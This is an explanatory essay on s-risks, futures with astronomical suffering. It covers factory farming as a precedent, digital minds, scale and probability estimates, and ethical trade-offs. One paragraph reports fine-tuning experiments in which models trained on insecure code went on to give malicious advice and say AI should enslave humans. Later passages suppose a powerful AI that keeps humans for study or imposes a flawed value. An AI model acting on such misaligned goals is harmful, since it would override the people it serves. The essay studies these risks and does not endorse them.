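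Sotala and Gloor describe three kinds of outcome, and one future can fit more than one of them:

- Astronomical suffering: only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all that came before.
- Net suffering: at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- Pan-generational net suffering: the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

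An s-risk can therefore occur in a future that is mostly good. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so average welfare would hardly change, and an observer who tracked only the average would miss more misery than Earth has ever contained.

### Three ways it could happen

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. For example, an AI might simulate vast numbers of people to predict how real people will behave, and the simulated people might be able to suffer.

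Agential s-risks come from someone who intends the harm. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to torture huge numbers of digital minds unless the other gave in. Sadism, hatred and revenge could have similar results, especially if cruel people held great power.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, wild animals might be going hungry and falling ill on a great many planets. Baumann worries least about this type because nobody has found any sign of life beyond Earth. If people took wild animals to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental rather than natural.

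Some current research is relevant to agential suffering risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists experiments in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models' answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. Developers could therefore produce a hostile system by accident. But a hostile answer is weak evidence that a system would pursue cruelty as a goal if it had the power to.

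### Why factory farming is the usual precedent

Factory farming is the standard example of how incidental suffering arises. Neither farmers nor the people who buy eggs want hens to suffer, but crowding makes eggs cheaper. Most people would prefer an egg from a contented hen at the same price, but many won't pay extra for it.

Farmers produced suffering on an enormous scale while aiming only for cheap food, and growing wealth and better technology didn't prevent it. This precedent answers an objection Daniel considers, that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that someone would have to aim for it. Sotala and Gloor cite 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012, and by 2024 the number of land animals slaughtered had reached 87.9 billion.

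Sotala and Gloor also report the more hopeful view of a writer named West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals, the desire for efficiency that led people to build factory farms would lead them to close the farms. On this view, the suffering lasts only until someone invents a cheaper method. But a later invention could bring it back if causing suffering became efficient again. West accepts that people might still fill game worlds with characters who can feel pain.

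### What keeps chickens in misery

To judge how far the comparison extends to AI, it helps to list what keeps chickens in their present condition:

- Their bodies yield meat and eggs, which people want.
- Raising them costs less than any substitute that people like as much.
- Their suffering doesn't reduce output enough to matter. Fast-growing broilers go lame more often than slower-growing ones, but they still produce cheaper meat.
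- They can't object effectively. A hen can struggle, but she can't strike, sue or vote.

If one of these conditions ended, the misery might end too. But many American horses went to slaughter after tractors replaced them, so an animal that loses its usefulness isn't necessarily safe.

### Humans under a more capable AI

People would probably not meet all four conditions for long. An AI that gained power before it had enough robots might use human workers, and it might keep living people to study. But a worker takes nearly twenty years to raise and needs food and sleep. Machines would probably soon do the same work with fewer resources, and simulations might replace living people in experiments.

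People have met all four conditions before. Slave traders sent close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, and the ability to speak and reason didn't protect them. West argues that industrial machines later reduced the demand for forced labor. If so, an AI with cheap robots would have little reason to farm people, but also little practical reason to keep them alive.

The exception is an AI whose goal requires people to exist, so that machines can't replace them, but which is mistaken about what is good for them. Sotala and Gloor discuss this using Bostrom's term "flawed realization", which describes an AI that learns human values almost correctly. They point out that some Victorians opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought preventing the improper dreams it might cause was more important than preventing pain. An AI that learned a value like that could impose it on everyone.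 An AI that valued long life above everything else might refuse to let people in agony die.

In that case people would be useful to the AI and impossible to replace, and their suffering wouldn't count against its goal. They could object, but a far more capable AI wouldn't need to give in. This danger differs from that of factory farming because it comes from an attempt to care for people rather than from cheap production. An AI with nearly the right values could therefore cause more suffering than one with completely alien values, which might simply kill everyone.

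### Digital minds

The comparison with chickens fits digital minds better. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Nobody has established that any such system exists. If developers built them, most would probably be made for useful work, such as answering customers, keeping people company or running experiments, so they would meet the first condition almost by design.

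It is harder to say whether a substitute, such as a program that does the same work but feels nothing or only pleasure, would need fewer resources. Baumann notes that animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that learning with negative signals may be more efficient. But evolution had to work with nerves and hormones, and a negative number in a training program isn't necessarily felt by anything. Sotala and Gloor add that the amount of suffering depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering might create huge numbers of them without noticing. Suffering would be much rarer if it requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

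Nobody knows whether suffering would reduce a digital mind's output either. Bostrom worried that anxious minds might work harder than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about a future economy of copied human brains, expects the copies to work most of the time and be generally happy. Some experts Caviola and Saad surveyed think companies will prefer happy systems because they are more stable or easier to sell. Sotala and Gloor point out that Hanson's hopeful picture depends on productivity and happiness happening to go together. Broiler chickens are a counterexample, because the fastest-growing birds suffer most.

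Digital minds might be unable to object for reasons that don't apply to people. Daniel imagines a first generation that is "voiceless", with no way to communicate in writing. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes systems designed to suppress their own desires. A language model, by contrast, has learned from human writing and could complain of pain without feeling any, so people would have reason to doubt even a true complaint. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel.

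So digital minds could meet all four conditions if they can suffer and the cheapest design includes suffering. A breeder can't remove a chicken's capacity for pain, but a developer who understood digital suffering might remove it from one system and copy the result a billion times. Without that understanding, a developer could make a billion copies of a mind in distress.

### How large is astronomical?

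Baumann says that animal farming doesn't count as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. The same standard excludes many terrible human futures.

If an AI kept eight billion people as farmers now keep broilers, their suffering at any moment would match that of about 24 billion chickens, on the estimate that a chicken can feel about a third as much as a human. That is slightly fewer than the 27 billion poultry now alive. At the low end of the estimate's range, a chicken can feel only 0.2 percent as much as a human, and the suffering would match that of 4 trillion chickens, about 150 times the present number of poultry. Either amount would be among the worst things ever to happen, but neither is clearly large enough to meet the definition of a suffering risk, whose threshold also includes everything wild animals have suffered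 over hundreds of millions of years.

Such misery could still reach that scale if it lasted long enough. Over a billion years, the eight billion would live through a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ years of it. Most writers on s-risks instead expect the scale to come from the number of minds suffering, so their scenarios usually involve artificial minds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, describes trillions of them doing computational work in terrible conditions.

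Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a trillion of those minds suffered, ten trillion minds would be suffering, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Digital minds might also run faster than brains. Daniel illustrates this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator waits a few seconds while a digital copy of a woman endures months of solitary confinement.

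Forecasts for the next few decades are far smaller. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. It counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. In its median case, most of these digital minds are virtual friends, assistants and game characters. The very high totals come from simulated people and replacements for office workers.

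If every one of several billion digital minds suffered as much as a person can, their suffering would be comparable in scale to that of factory farming. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* warns that billions or trillions of suffering AIs could surpass all the suffering that humans have inflicted in history. This is a lower bar than the usual definition of a suffering risk (s-risk), because it excludes suffering from disease, hunger and nature. Meeting the usual definition would probably require far more computing power than Earth now has, and perhaps the settlement of space.

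### How likely are suffering risks?

Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. S-risks would require superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can suffer, and he thought both plausible. He therefore rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that one should act to avoid it however unlikely it is.

His argument shows that s-risks are possible without any exotic new assumption, but it doesn't show that they are nearly as likely as extinction. An AI that was indifferent to people might kill them. To cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk, it would also have to create enormous numbers of minds that can suffer, and find their suffering useful or not worth preventing. However, people could also cause suffering on that scale while fully in control of AI, much as they are in control of the chickens they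 farm.

Althaus and Gloor reply to doubts about particular scenarios by pointing out that only one scenario has to happen. If there were ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent. But the routes aren't independent, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, most of the routes are ruled out at once.

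Recent surveys address the question only indirectly. Caviola and Saad polled 67 experts in February and March 2025. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. The experts also expected that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

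The survey then asked how digital minds would fare overall ten years after the first appeared, assuming the first was a machine-learning system built by 2040. Answers ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. Among the 52 people who answered, the median was 5, the mean was 4.4, and 20 percent expected a negative balance. Worried respondents mentioned exploitation, dull tasks, a lack of legal protection and distress during training. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, and that digital minds might be able to change their own feelings.

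The 20 percent is a share of experts, not a probability, so multiplying it by 65 percent doesn't give the chance of an s-risk. A slightly negative balance in the first decade is also far from astronomical suffering, and a positive balance doesn't rule out an s-risk, as the example of one unhappy being in ten billion shows. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

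Other experts are much more skeptical. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes AI welfare and rights among 24 kinds of risk. One anonymous participant who had published on the subject thought current development methods were extremely unlikely to lead to conscious AI, and mentioned a figure of 0.0001 percent. The participant added that in that one case in a million, the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. If it were more than a million times worse, the expected suffering would still exceed that of factory farming. This is close to the reasoning Daniel wanted to avoid, because the result depends on multiplying a tiny guess by an enormous one.

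People who think s-risks are improbable can also point out that almost nobody wants them. A civilization able to settle space would presumably have the resources to give its members decent lives, as Bostrom once argued. Sotala and Gloor describe a related argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which some future societies use part of their resources to create as much pleasure as possible, while a few cruel ones create as much suffering as possible. If pleasure and suffering take equal energy to produce, even a slight tendency toward kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering. That makes a net-suffering outcome less likely, but the cruel minority could still create an astronomical amount of suffering.

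Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, if extreme happiness is as good as extreme suffering is bad. They reject the ratio of a million to one, happiness to suffering, that some prominent effective altruists had given them in conversation. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.) They also think a few unlikely but wonderful futures account for most of the expected happiness, so a typical future could be much worse than the average.

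None of this supports a precise probability for s-risks. There are fairly strong reasons to think they are possible, but only weak reasons to think they are nearly as likely as extinction. The largest uncertainty is whether digital minds can suffer and, if they can, how much it would cost to build ones that don't.

### Weighing extreme suffering

People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much s-risks matter. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, so 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ equally miserable ones are bad. They would want to prevent the suffering of 10²⁵ beings, but they might accept it if it were necessary for 10³⁵ happy lives to exist.

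Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and so would reject the same future. This view is milder than negative utilitarianism, but at this scale it has much the same implications. Among 10³⁵ people, some would almost certainly suffer terribly, however careful everyone was, so anyone who accepts this view would have to prefer a lifeless universe to a nearly perfect civilization.

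Sotala and Gloor also mention the view, which they trace to Epicurus and Buddhism, that happiness is simply the absence of suffering. On this view, a person absorbed in a book and free from craving is as well off as someone in ecstasy. There is also no reason to create happy beings, because a being that never exists lacks nothing. Many people would reply that they value joy for itself and would not trade the best day of their life for dreamless sleep.

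Most positions lie between these, and Althaus and Gloor describe them with a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Someone who thinks each unit of suffering cancels 10 units of happiness would value that future at 50, while someone who thinks it cancels 50 would value it at −150. They agree about what will happen, but if nothing else matters, only the first has reason to want humanity to survive.

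### Whether preventing extinction is enough

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. Each ticket makes it more likely that there will be a future, but it doesn't make a good future more likely than a bad one.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express a similar point as a formula:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If S is 0.8 and F is 10, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Raising S to 0.9 increases this to 9, and so does raising F to 11.25. But if F were −10, raising S from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the value from −8 to −9.

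MacAskill and Trammell don't claim that F is negative. They conclude that improving the future is about as important as making sure there is one. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that improving the future has more potential and gets less attention than ensuring survival, but is probably harder. Someone who thinks s-risks are very unlikely could therefore still agree that survival is not enough.

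Some work helps only with survival. Daniel cites disaster shelters and measures against a deadly pandemic, which might save humanity without changing how it later treats other minds. Designing an AI to switch itself off reliably after a thousand years would help only with suffering. The AI might still kill everyone in its first week, but it couldn't cause suffering that lasted a million years.

Knutsson (2025) observes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that reducing one of these risks may increase another. AI alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals its developers intend, could have this effect if it only partly succeeded. An AI that cared about people in a distorted way might be less likely to kill them and more likely to keep them in misery. Sotala and Gloor discuss the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human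 values, because a single reversed sign would then be enough to make it pursue the exact opposite of those values.

Even people who care mostly about suffering usually don't recommend opposing humanity's survival. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space settlement to increase total suffering. But because many people want it, he advises against trying to prevent it and suggests working to make that future good if it happens. Althaus and Gloor also favor cooperating with those who work to prevent extinction.

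Research into what makes a system capable of suffering would be useful on nearly all of these views, because developers need to know which designs can suffer to avoid creating miserable minds. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed leaned slightly in favor of a ban on creating digital minds until 2040. A ban would allow time for that research, though some experts worried that it would only postpone the first digital minds to a more dangerous period. It would also be hard to enforce while nobody can tell whether a system feels anything, whereas people knew that chickens were alive when they began to farm them.
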